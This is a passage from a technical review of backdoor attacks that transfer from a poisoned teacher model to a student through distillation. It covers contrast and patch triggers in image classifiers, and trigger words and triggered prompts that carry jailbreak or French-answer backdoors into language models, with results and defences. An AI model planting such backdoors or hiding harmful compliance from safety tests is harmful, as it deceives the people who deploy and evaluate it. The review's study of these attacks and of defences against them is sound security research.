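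The attacker then sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the images, 1% by default, exceeds it. In INK-I, the version that flips labels, the attacker relabels every image above the threshold as the target class without changing its pixels. A model trained on this data learns to predict the target class for high-contrast images.

The other version, INK-L, leaves the labels correct, so the attacker has to edit images until high contrast occurs only in the target class. If an image from another class lies above the threshold, they lower its contrast until it falls below. They also take up to 250 images of the target class, use PGD to make them hard to recognise, as Turner and colleagues did, and then raise their contrast past the threshold. On CIFAR-10 this meant editing 245 target images and 1,745 others, about 4% of the training set. The two versions appear in the results tables as RSBA-CI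 (for "clean image") and RSBA-CL ("clean label").

### Raising the contrast at test time

To activate the backdoor, the attacker pushes the image's variance over the threshold:

x′ = m · (x − min x)^γ + (1 − m) · x

Here min x is the darkest value in the pixel's colour channel, γ controls how much the difference between bright and dark pixels increases, and m is the altered image's share of the blend. Liu and colleagues used γ = 6 and m = 0.1.

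Taken literally, the formula with these settings produces far more contrast than the 0.1 suggests, and far more than any photograph has. Liu and colleagues assume standardised pixel values, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means a range of roughly −2 to 2. A pixel one unit above the darkest gains about 0.1, but a pixel three units above it gains about 73. An ordinary image file can't store such a value, so saving the picture would turn its brighter areas plain white. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker who wants a subtler trigger can edit the pixels individually, but the high success rates may be partly due to overshooting the threshold by so much.

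### How the student inherits the backdoor

Suppose a user distils the teacher on 50,000 trusted images with about the same spread of contrast as the teacher's training data. If the trigger is contrast in the top 1%, about 500 of these images contain it. If high contrast is equally common in all ten classes, about 50 of the 500 belong to the target class, and the teacher mislabels the other 450 as the target. The student learns from these soft labels that high contrast means the target class. Ma and colleagues reached an ASR of about 75% with 500 poisoned images, but here the user supplied all of the images that carry the trigger.

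Liu and colleagues tested four settings. The first used the same dataset and architecture for teacher and student, and the second used a different student architecture. The third used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and mixes CIFAR-10 images with others. In the fourth, they removed every image of the target class, "airplane", from the distillation set. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

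| Setting | WaNet | LIRA | INK-I | INK-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, before distillation | 98.6% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Same data, same architecture | 2.9% | 1.4% | 99.5% | 28.4% |
| Different architecture | 1.7% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Different dataset | 2.1% | 1.5% | 99.2% | 81.8% |
| No target-class images | 1.1% | 0.7% | 99.0% | 11.7% |

Distillation barely weakens INK-I. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the attack also succeeded against students more than 99% of the time in all three settings tested. It works even when the distillation set contains no airplanes, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s from the soft labels of other digits.

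INK-L's students had an ASR of only 2.8% to 8.6% on GTSRB, so the claim that the attack survives distillation holds only for the version that flips labels. Liu and colleagues explain that the backdoor is harder to learn when the labels are correct, but the teacher learned it well enough to reach an ASR of 98.9%. Perhaps INK-L teaches the model to recognise artificially raised contrast, since the attacker edited every high-contrast image it learned from. Trusted photographs contain only natural contrast, which may not trigger the backdoor very often.

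INK-I and INK-L use the same activation formula, so if extreme contrast alone made any model answer "airplane", the INK-L students would have done so too. They did not, so INK-I's students must have learned the rule from their teacher.

### What the proof assumes

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that INK survives distillation. They treat every pixel value as an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance σ². Averaging c colour channels reduces the variance to σ²/c, and a standard result then gives the distribution of V for an image with n = hw pixels:

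V ~ a·σ² / (c·(n − 1)) · χ²(n − 1)

Users normally standardise their data, so σ = 1 and the distribution of V depends only on the images' size and number of channels. The distribution should therefore be the same for every dataset of 32×32 colour images, and the attacker's threshold should cut off the same share of each.

But this distribution is narrow. A χ² variable with k degrees of freedom has mean k and standard deviation √(2k), so its relative spread is √(2/k). For a 32×32 image, k is 1,023 and the spread is about 4.4%. Under the proof's assumptions, nearly all images would have about the same contrast, and the top 1% would start only about 10% above the average. There would be no high-contrast images, such as a black dog on snow, and the attacker would have almost no tail to use.

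Real photographs differ much more in variance because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. An image that is half sky and half field behaves as if it had only a few independent pixels. With 20 independent pixels, for instance, the spread would be about 32%. The colour channels also tend to rise and fall together, so averaging them reduces the variance by less than a factor of three.

Standardisation doesn't help either, because it fixes the variance over the whole dataset but not within each image. If σ were 1 for every image, INK would have nothing to select. The attack therefore relies on images that violate the proof's assumption that every image is typical.

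The claim therefore depends on the experiments. The attack requires only that enough images in the user's dataset have variance above the threshold. CINIC-10 met this condition, but it includes CIFAR-10 images, so it isn't a very demanding test. A collection with uniform lighting, such as product photographs from one studio, might contain hardly any high-contrast images.

### Later attacks with natural patterns

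*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that there is less research on backdoors that respond to natural features than on those with artificial triggers. Natural features also work as triggers in text, where De Muri and colleagues build them from common words. For images, Liu and colleagues suggested that an attacker could replace overall variance with a statistic of the image's frequencies or of a few pixel positions.

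Lee and colleagues' attack, DAR, uses both kinds of feature and chooses the pattern with an algorithm. The spatial version compares the 4×4 patches in the bottom right corner of the training images and finds the one around which the smallest circle contains a given share of all patches. The attacker relabels the images whose patches fall inside this circle as the target class, and later activates the backdoor by pasting the central patch into a new image. The frequency version does the same with an image's lowest frequencies, which describe its broad layout of light and dark.

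DAR shows that natural triggers work at ImageNet scale. After distillation from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.2% for the spatial version and 96.7% for the frequency version. A second, smaller pair of models gave 94.8% and 99.0%. For students with quite different architectures, including the transformer DeiT, the ASR ranged from 85% to 96%. It was still 95% or more after distillation on synthetic images, which reduced clean accuracy to about 15%.

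One result seems to conflict with INK. When Lee and colleagues distilled on 50 ImageNet classes and left out the target class, DAR's ASR was exactly zero. They conclude that leaving out the class removed the clean images that carry the rule, but the relabelled images come from all classes, so many images with the natural pattern should have remained. A simpler explanation would be that the student had no output for the missing class.

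### When the student also trains on trusted labels

Liu and colleagues don't report how much weight, if any, the trusted labels had in their students' loss. This weight matters because, with a natural trigger, the dataset contains the correct label for each of the 450 images that the teacher mislabels, so the labels contradict the teacher. If the teacher gives the target a probability of 0.95, the weighted average from the previous section predicts that the student will choose the correct label once λ falls below about 0.53.

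Lee and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet at a temperature of 4. The spatial version's ASR fell from 94.8% at λ = 0.7 to 74.1% at 0.6 and 52.5% at 0.5, roughly where the formula puts the turning point. The frequency version's ASR was still 94.8% at λ = 0.5. The higher temperature may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that the attacker imposes the exact centre of the pattern at test time, while most natural examples lie further out. A student with no clear prediction for those examples may still predict the target class for the attacker's version.

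Lee and colleagues did not test λ below 0.5, and lower values might well help. For Wang and Zhao's artificial trigger, the students' ASR fell from 97.4% at λ = 0.5 to 86.1% at 0.3 and 18.5% at 0.1. No clean image contained that trigger, so the labels never conflicted with the teacher's output on it. Trusted labels should, if anything, work better against a natural trigger, which clean images do contain.

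### Ordinary images that set off the backdoor

A BadNets-style backdoor hardly ever fires by accident because its trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, is rare, but high contrast is much more common. With the contrast threshold at the top 1%, about 1% of ordinary images should lie above it, and a model that has learned the rule well will give most of them the target label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explicitly allows for this in its definition of an attack, which lets the attacker use a clean image unchanged if it already activates the backdoor.

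Liu and colleagues report no false trigger rate for INK. In a variant for images without standardisation, clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise. Average test accuracy would also understate the problem of false triggers in some uses. For example, a car's camera may produce high-contrast images for minutes at a time when the car drives into low sun.

DAR's accuracy figures allow a better estimate. The clean ResNet-50 teacher was 76.7% accurate. If 5% of images contain the spatial pattern and the teacher assigns all of them to the target class, accuracy should fall by about 3.8 points, and it fell by 3.6. The frequency version relabels 3% of the images, so the expected loss is 2.3 points, and the actual loss was 2.1. BadNets lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The teachers seem to misclassify nearly every ordinary image that contains the pattern. The ResNet-18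 students lost less than this predicts, 2.0 points for the spatial version and 0.4 for the frequency version, probably because the trusted labels corrected many of the errors on images that naturally contain the pattern.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. They trained a generative network to find a variation within each class, such as the background colour, that a classifier can learn from very few examples. Their attack, GCB, exceeded 90% ASR on six datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. When they instead relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images and used a network to make test images similarly dark, the ASR was only 42.9%, far below INK's 99.7% for a trigger that sounds just as natural. This may be because the INK attacker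 can push contrast far beyond the natural range. Nobody has tested whether GCB survives distillation.

### The defences tested so far

Liu and colleagues tested whether image augmentation destroys the trigger, using noise, distortion, shifts and rotations, shrinking with padding, and a blur combined with shrinking. On CIFAR-10, INK-I's ASR never fell below 96.8%, while WaNet's dropped to between 40% and 62%. On traffic signs, INK-I did about as well as LIRA, and its lowest ASR was 86.9%. Noise raised INK-I's ASR there from 96.2% to 98.2%, which makes sense because noise adds variance. A noisy camera should therefore set off the backdoor by accident more often.

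For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor. INK has no patch to find, and the poisoned models scored close to a clean one.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly activate, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. INK's ASR stayed high throughout the pruning. Lee and colleagues' analysis of DAR suggests why. They identified the channels that contributed most to the target on triggered images and measured their activity on clean images. WaNet's channels ranked in about the bottom 1%, whereas DAR's were mostly near the middle or above, so pruning DAR's channels would damage the model's performance on clean images.

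Fine-pruning lowered the ASR of DAR's spatial version to between 44% and 51%, and CLP, which removes channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input, cut it to zero. Neither did much against the frequency version. Against GCB, eight of nine recent defences left an ASR above 70%. The exception, MSPC, lowered it to 23.9% by looking for images whose predicted class stays the same as their pixel values are scaled up. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes more generally that even defences designed for semantic triggers can become less effective when the attacker hides the trigger in legitimate variation.

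### Simple checks that nobody has published

The obvious countermeasure to INK is to normalise the contrast of each image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All images then have about the same variance, so none stands out to the teacher. None of these studies tested this. It would probably reduce accuracy, because the teacher learned from images without this treatment. It would also protect only against triggers that use overall contrast. A 4×4 patch in a corner would survive with slightly different pixel values, as would the pattern of light and dark in DAR's frequency version. In Liu and colleagues' variant for unstandardised images, standardisation is itself the trigger, so a user who normalised only at test time might activate the backdoor.

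The second check is to compare the teacher's predictions with trusted labels at different levels of variance. A user could sort 50,000 images by V and divide them into 100 groups of 500. The predictions of a teacher with INK-I should match the labels on only about 10% of the top group, and nearly all the wrong predictions should be the same class. A clean teacher might also do worse on extreme images, but it would be odd for it to assign 450 of them to the same wrong class. Liu and colleagues mention filtering out images with unusual statistics but did not test it. They argue that a defender doesn't know which statistic the attacker chose.

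That reply is fair for filtering but less so for a comparison with trusted labels, where the user can start from the errors. If the teacher wrongly predicts one class far more often than the others, the user can check what those images have in common. Xu and colleagues found that CleanLab, a tool for finding label errors, failed to isolate GCB's relabelled images. But CleanLab relied on the predictions of a model that had learned the false labels, whereas trusted labels give the user an independent source to compare against.

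The user may not need labels to detect DAR. Each class should appear about ten times in 10,000 varied ImageNet pictures, but a teacher that assigns 5% of ordinary images to the target class would predict it about 500 times.

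## Triggers built from words common in the distillation text

High contrast works as a trigger because it occurs in ordinary images, but this also means that ordinary images can set it off. An attacker who targets a language model can avoid much of this problem by using a trigger made of several words. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from three words that are each common in the instructions people use for distillation but seldom occur together. Their method, T-MTB, relies on the individual words to transfer the backdoor to the student and on the rarity of the combination to keep it hidden.

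### Rare trigger words mostly fail

De Muri and colleagues first tested six backdoors that other researchers had planted in versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The triggers were strings such as "BadMagic", "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024". After distillation on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, most of the backdoors were missing from the students, because the trigger words hardly ever occur in ordinary instructions. One of the six attacks, CTBA, already used a combination of words, including "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", but T-MTB combines everyday words instead.

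Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found the same with teachers from three model families, which they trained to refuse any request containing the string "tq". When none of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained "tq", the students refused on it no more often than on other two-letter strings, to within 0.4 percentage points. (Rare triggers do transfer once a few prompts contain them, as *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* reports.)

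However, Sumit and colleagues may have been too strict in counting only refusals that began with the exact sentence the teacher had learned. In a similar test in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found no refusals from any student by exact matching, but a language model acting as judge found many that were worded differently. With "BadMagic" as the trigger, students trained only on the teacher's text refused at most 3.5% of triggered prompts, while students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused between 5.5% and 41.5%, although they had never seen the trigger. Some of this could be a reaction to any strange word, since Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with clean ones, and one group of Sumit and colleagues' teachers refused 51% of prompts containing a two-letter string that was not the trigger.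 Still, it seems safer to conclude that backdoors triggered by rare words transfer weakly than that they don't transfer at all.

### Choosing the words and training the teacher

The attacker guesses which dataset the user will distil on, counts the words in its instructions, leaving out very short words and stopwords such as "the", and picks a pool of k common words. Any h words from the pool, placed anywhere in the prompt, form a trigger. In the main experiments k and h are both 3, so there is only one trigger. For Alpaca the words were "following", "given" and "sentence", which occur 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 times. All three appear together in 128 instructions. For a set of programming tasks the words were "python", "query" and "javascript", which never appear together.

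De Muri and colleagues compared six rules for picking the words. One picked the most frequent words, another picked frequent words that never all occur together, and a third, included for comparison, picked words absent from the dataset. Frequent words generally transferred better, but no rule was best for every dataset. The main results use whichever rule gave the highest ASR for each dataset and scenario, which makes them somewhat optimistic. A real attacker would have to distil trial students to find the best words, a step the attack otherwise avoids.

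The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher. De Muri and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights, and tested two targets:

- In the jailbreaking scenario, the teacher complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger and refuses them otherwise.
- In the other scenario, the teacher answers in French when the trigger is present. Its training data consisted of 40,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and 10,000 with the trigger words inserted and a French answer. French answers are harmless, but they make a demanding test because the distillation data is almost entirely in English.

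Before training, the researchers removed every example that already contained one of the trigger words. "Sentence" therefore appears in the teacher's training data only alongside "given" and "following", and only with the target behaviour. As a result, the teacher is not trained to ignore "sentence" when it appears without the other two words.

### How one word carries part of the rule

That gap in the training data is probably what lets the backdoor through. A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose that each trigger word in a prompt raises the log-odds of a French answer by the same amount, w:

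log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·n

Here p is the probability of a French answer, n is the number of trigger words in the prompt, and b is the starting point for a prompt with none. The table uses invented values, with b = −9 for both models, w = 4 for the teacher, and w = 3 for a student that learned the effect imperfectly.

| Trigger words in the prompt | Teacher, chance of French | Student, chance of French |
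|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

With one trigger word, the teacher still answers in English more than 99% of the time, so a user who reads its answers won't notice anything. But its probability of answering in French is over fifty times higher than usual, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to this shift in thousands of instructions. The student learns a separate effect for each word, and the effects add up when an attacker puts all three words in one prompt. Real networks are more complicated, but this simplified model shows how a student could learn the rule without ever being trained on the complete trigger.

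To test the role of single words, De Muri and colleagues split Alpaca into instructions with and without trigger words. They distilled on the instructions without them, then added the rest back in stages. In both scenarios, the backdoor transferred more strongly as they added more of these instructions. In a second version, they first added the instructions with all three words, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the transfer came with the last group, which they think is likely because that group is by far the largest. The test therefore doesn't show that an instruction with one trigger word contributes more than an instruction with three, but it does suggest that the 128 complete triggers in Alpaca contributed little to the transfer.

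The jailbreak transferred poorly with single-word triggers. Larger pools often helped, although a pool of exactly three worked best for three-word triggers. This roughly fits the same explanation, since with a larger pool, more instructions contain a piece of the trigger.

### How much of the backdoor reaches the student

The researchers tested jailbreaking on 300 harmful requests in ten categories, and French on 500 prompts from real ChatGPT users. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and each figure is the average of three runs. Besides Llama, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model. The table gives the results when the attacker guessed correctly that the user would distil on Alpaca.

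| Teacher → student | Target | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Llama 3 | French | 92.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B → 7B | French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3 | Jailbreak | 99.0% | 23.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | Jailbreak | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
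| Llama 2 7B → 7B | Jailbreak | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

The French results are strong. A student of a clean Llama 3 teacher answered in French 0% of the time, so nearly all of the 62.8% must come from the backdoor. (The first and third rows have identical student figures, which may be a copying slip in the paper.)

The jailbreaking results are more mixed. The student of a clean Llama 3 teacher already complied with 10% of the harmful requests, so the trigger makes the backdoored student only about 14 points worse than an ordinary one. The backdoored student's 1.9% compliance rate without the trigger should worry a user more, because a routine safety test would favour that model. The backdoored teacher's training data included many refusals, and its student refuses more reliably than an ordinary student until the trigger appears.

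For two of the four pairs, the jailbreak did not transfer as a hidden backdoor. The Mistral student complied with harmful requests about equally often with and without the trigger, and the Qwen student complied with 45.3% of them without it. Both students are unsafe, but testers can see this without knowing the trigger. De Muri and colleagues conclude that the attack generalises well across model families, but this is true only of the French results.

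French transfers better than jailbreaking, even though it requires words that hardly occur in the distillation data. This may be because Alpaca's instructions are mostly harmless. A jailbroken model and a normal one will both answer a harmless instruction, so the teacher's answers rarely reflect its greater compliance, whereas a tendency towards French can show in the first word of any answer.

The Llama 3 student's jailbreaking ASR also varied with its training settings, from 11% to 79%, although De Muri and colleagues call the attack robust to them. The highest values came with large learning rates that also damaged the student. At an ASR of 79%, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.38 instead of 0.60. But with LoRA and a fairly high learning rate, the ASR was 48.2% and the MMLU score was still 0.58. A usable student can therefore have a much higher ASR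 than the 23.9% in the table.

A user comparing teachers on standard tests would have little reason to avoid the backdoored ones. Backdoored Llama 3 teachers scored 0.65 to 0.66 on MMLU, against 0.68 for the original model. The only noticeable drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The jailbreaking teachers fell from 0.55 to between 0.45 and 0.47 on that test, while the French ones did not get worse.

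### When the attacker guesses the wrong dataset

De Muri and colleagues also distilled the Llama 3 teachers with the Alpaca trigger on three other public datasets: Code Alpaca (programming tasks), ShareGPT (conversations shared by ChatGPT users) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics problems). The third column gives the combined frequency of "following", "given" and "sentence" in each dataset.

| Distillation set | Examples | Occurrences of the three words | ASR, French | ASR, jailbreak | Clean teacher's student, harmful requests answered |
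|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 13,802 | 62.8% | 23.9% | 10% |
| Code Alpaca | 20,000 | 6,591 | 50.2% | 8.9% | 9% |
| ShareGPT | 50,000 | 5,563 | 13.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 25,000 | 2,329 | 10.6% | 24.0% | 20% |

The ASR for French falls in the same order as the number of occurrences. This is what one would expect if single words carry the backdoor, though four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways. It also means that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which dataset the user will choose, as long as the trigger uses words that are common in it. Words like "given" are common in most English instructions.

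The jailbreaking results are less alarming than De Muri and colleagues' summary that the backdoor transferred to unanticipated datasets in almost all cases. On Code Alpaca and ShareGPT, the trigger raised the student's compliance with jailbreaking requests from about 2% to 8 or 9%, but an ordinary student complies with 9% of them, so the attacker gained nothing over a clean model.

An attacker who is unsure which dataset will be used for distillation can also choose trigger words for several datasets at once. When De Muri and colleagues chose words for ShareGPT as well, the jailbreaking ASR on ShareGPT rose from 7.8% to 37.7%, and adding Code Alpaca raised it to 59.9%. However, the attack on the original target became weaker. With words chosen for all four datasets, the ASR for French on Alpaca fell from 62.8% to 12.9%. Covering more datasets can also make the teacher's backdoor easier to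 detect, as the French teacher's false trigger rate rose from 4.4% with the Alpaca words alone to 12.3% after ShareGPT was added.

The attack failed most clearly on mathematics. Trigger words chosen for the mathematics set, such as "triangle" and "integers", are rare in other datasets and transferred poorly to them. Even when the attacker's guess covered all four datasets, students distilled on the mathematics set answered in French only 0.8% of the time. Students of a clean teacher were also twice as likely to comply with harmful requests after distillation on mathematics as after distillation on Alpaca, which leaves a jailbreaking backdoor less room to increase compliance.

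### What the attack assumes

The attacker has to control the teacher's training. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to another company's training data can't remove the thousands of normal examples that contain "given" or "sentence". Those examples would train the teacher to treat each word alone as harmless, which might eliminate the partial effect the attack depends on. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether poisoning only a small part of the teacher's data could work. For now, the realistic attacker is someone who publishes a fine-tuned model and hopes people download it.

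It seems reasonable to assume that an attacker can predict which dataset a hobbyist or small company will use. The data is harder to predict when a company distils on its own customers' questions, though the results for Code Alpaca suggest that general words would still give an attacker some chance. The tests provide little evidence about users who filter or mix datasets, which would change how often each word occurs.

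The student also needs access to the teacher's output probabilities. In the simple model above, a prompt with one trigger word gets a French answer less than 1% of the time, so a student that trains only on written answers would rarely see one. Mansurov and colleagues later tested a trigger of this type. Students that matched probabilities refused up to 85.5% of triggered prompts, while students that trained on text alone refused at most 3%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its probabilities, so in the most likely scenario the attacker can count on the user having them, though many users train on text anyway.

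### Defences against composite triggers

De Muri and colleagues tested no defences in the first version of their paper, from October 2025, and left them to future work. The abstract of the later version mentions a study of potential defences but gives no results. The experiments on transfer offer some guidance on defences.

Searching the prompts for the complete trigger won't help, because the backdoor can transfer without it. Sumit and colleagues say the same about their own results, in which keeping triggered prompts out of the data stopped a rare trigger in every model family. Removing every instruction that contains any of the trigger words should work much better, since transfer in the split-Alpaca experiment was weakest without those words. But the user would have to know the words, and could lose up to a quarter of Alpaca.

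Given Mansurov and colleagues' results, training on the teacher's text and ignoring its probabilities looks like the most practical precaution, although it discards information that helps the student learn. Switching to an unusual dataset should help against an attacker who expected a popular one. It helped more against the jailbreak backdoor than against the French one, which still reached 50.2% on Code Alpaca.

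A user could also look for the trigger words directly. Publishers often fine-tune a public base model, so the user can run the suspect teacher and its base on the same prompts and measure how far their probabilities diverge. If the simple model is roughly right, the divergence should be unusually large on prompts that contain "given", "following" or "sentence". The user could rank a few thousand common words this way without guessing the target. For jailbreaking, the prompts would have to include requests that the base model refuses, since harmless ones may show no difference. Fine-tuning will also have changed the teacher in many ways unrelated to the backdoor, and only an experiment could show whether the three words stand out from those changes.

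## Adding triggered prompts to a language model's distillation set

De Muri and colleagues built triggers from common words because ordinary prompts seldom contain rare words. A cruder solution is to keep a rare trigger and add a few prompts containing it to the distillation set. These prompts don't need malicious answers, because the backdoored teacher responds to the trigger during distillation and the student learns from that response. A user who searches the data for harmful text will therefore find none.

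The attacker can publish these prompts as companion data for the teacher. The attacker can also plant them in sources from which the user collects prompts. Three studies from October and November 2026 tested this attack, two of them with on-policy distillation.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

In ordinary distillation, a language model (the student) trains on text that the teacher or somebody else wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the ones before it. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it must continue from text unlike its training data, and its errors accumulate.

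In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. This takes little compute, because the smaller student generates the text and the larger teacher processes each answer only once. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which used the method to raise a model's score on a mathematics contest from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%.

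The usual loss is

L = E[ (1/|y|) · Σₖ KL( q(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<k₎) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before token k. As before, p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The data contains no labels, so the distillation weight λ is effectively 1.

The order of p and q matters. The first section's loss used forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), which weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), uses the student's. Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the trigger makes the backdoored teacher give "Sure" a probability of 0.9. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the student's logit for "Sure", measured as the negative slope of the loss with respect to that logit.

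| Student's probability of "Sure" | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Forward KL pushes the student hardest when it is furthest from the teacher. Reverse KL barely pushes a student towards "Sure" when it almost never says it, but the push grows as "Sure" becomes more likely. With reverse KL, a backdoor should therefore enter slowly at first and then quickly.

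Many implementations save memory by scoring only some of the possible tokens, which makes the slow start worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) discusses the version that scores only the token the student generated. If the teacher gives that token a low probability, the loss makes it less likely but doesn't identify a better one, so an alternative that the student rarely generates gets little direct correction.

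### Fifty triggered prompts among ten thousand

The triggers in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, by Fu, Zheng and colleagues, are uncommon words that fit naturally into a sentence. One triggered prompt mentions an atlas lying beside some notes and then asks how to shoplift. The clean version has "map" instead of "atlas". The researchers fine-tuned teachers to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger and to refuse similar requests without it. Every teacher had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 85% and a false trigger rate of at most 10%.

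They then distilled these teachers into clean students in one pass over about 10,000 prompts. The four teacher-student pairs came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the largest had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, it exceeded 60% for several pairs, with a high of 89.2%.

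The attack also worked with other targets. At 2% exposure, a trigger that made the student misjudge the sentiment of film reviews had an ASR above 90% for all four pairs, usually with a false trigger rate below 5%. A trigger that made the student answer like a pirate had an ASR of 69% to 77%.

Fu and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation makes the backdoor problem worse by comparing it with three methods that use fixed answers from the same teacher. Teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and the exposure was 2%.

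| Method | Who writes the answers | Loss | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Reverse KL | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence-level distillation | Teacher | Cross-entropy on the text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Distillation with soft labels | Teacher | Forward KL | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher | Reverse KL | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The teacher answers most triggered requests harmfully, so the three offline students trained directly on harmful text. Surprisingly, they still picked up the backdoor less well than a student that wrote its own answers. The last row uses the same loss as the first, so the 36-point difference between them should come from whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers. The on-policy student possibly learns more because it starts out by refusing, and the teacher then assigns low probability to the words of the refusal.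 The offline student is trained to continue harmful answers but gets less correction where its own answers would differ from the teacher's.

The size of the difference is less certain than it appears in the table. The averages and spreads that Fu and colleagues report are consistent with three runs on only 20 to 40 test prompts each. They also used the same learning rate for every method, though the best rate may differ between methods. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared the two approaches on ordinary tasks, with students of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the learning rate and the direction of the KL explained substantially more of the variation than who wrote the answers. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each method before comparing ASRs. Still, the older methods gave an ASR of more than 50%, so avoiding on-policy distillation does not protect against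 the backdoor.

### Tracing the backdoor to the teacher's probabilities

Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful answer the student generated before the teacher could score it. The ASR still rose with trigger exposure, and the trend was similar to the one without the filter. They were testing whether the student might reinforce the backdoor by accident. Without the filter, the student occasionally generates a harmful answer by chance, the teacher scores it highly because the prompt contains the trigger, and the student becomes more likely to generate another.

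The student can learn the harmful behaviour from the teacher's scores on the student's own harmless answers. At the first token of a refusal, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including words such as "Sure" that the student did not write. Filtering the student's answers does not remove this comparison.

Two further experiments changed the teacher's scores directly. For each triggered prompt, Fu and colleagues made a clean version with the same meaning and recorded the teacher's log-probabilities for both, ℓ_T with the trigger and ℓ_C without it. They then split these into a shared part and a difference:

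M = (ℓ_C + ℓ_T)/2  Δ = (ℓ_C − ℓ_T)/2

In the Removed experiment, the student trained on M for both versions of each prompt, after M was rescaled so that its probabilities added up to 1. If the teacher gives "Sure" 90% with the trigger and 1% without it, the student's target is about 23% in both cases. In the Misdirected experiment, the researchers kept the difference but reversed its direction for half of the pairs, so in those pairs the clean prompt got the teacher's reaction to the trigger.

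With Removed, the gap between the ASR and the false trigger rate nearly disappeared in all four model pairs. Misdirected also weakened the backdoor, and in some settings reversed it, so that students misbehaved more often without the trigger than with it. The Removed result was almost inevitable, because a student can't learn to treat two prompts differently from targets that are the same for both. It still rules out other explanations, such as the unusual wording of the triggered prompts making students more compliant. It also suggests a defence, since a user who could estimate M would not need to know what the backdoor does.

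### A safety teacher with a hidden exception

Developers also use on-policy distillation to make models safer, with a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) backdoored such teachers by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the word "SUDO". The teachers answered 88% and 94% of harmful requests with the trigger, and 4% and 1% without it.

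The distillation set contained 1,000 clean prompts and 10 to 100 triggered ones, and the students trained on it for eight epochs (passes through the data). The table shows the students' ASR, averaged over five sets of harmful requests. "3B" means 3 billion parameters.

| Teacher → student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
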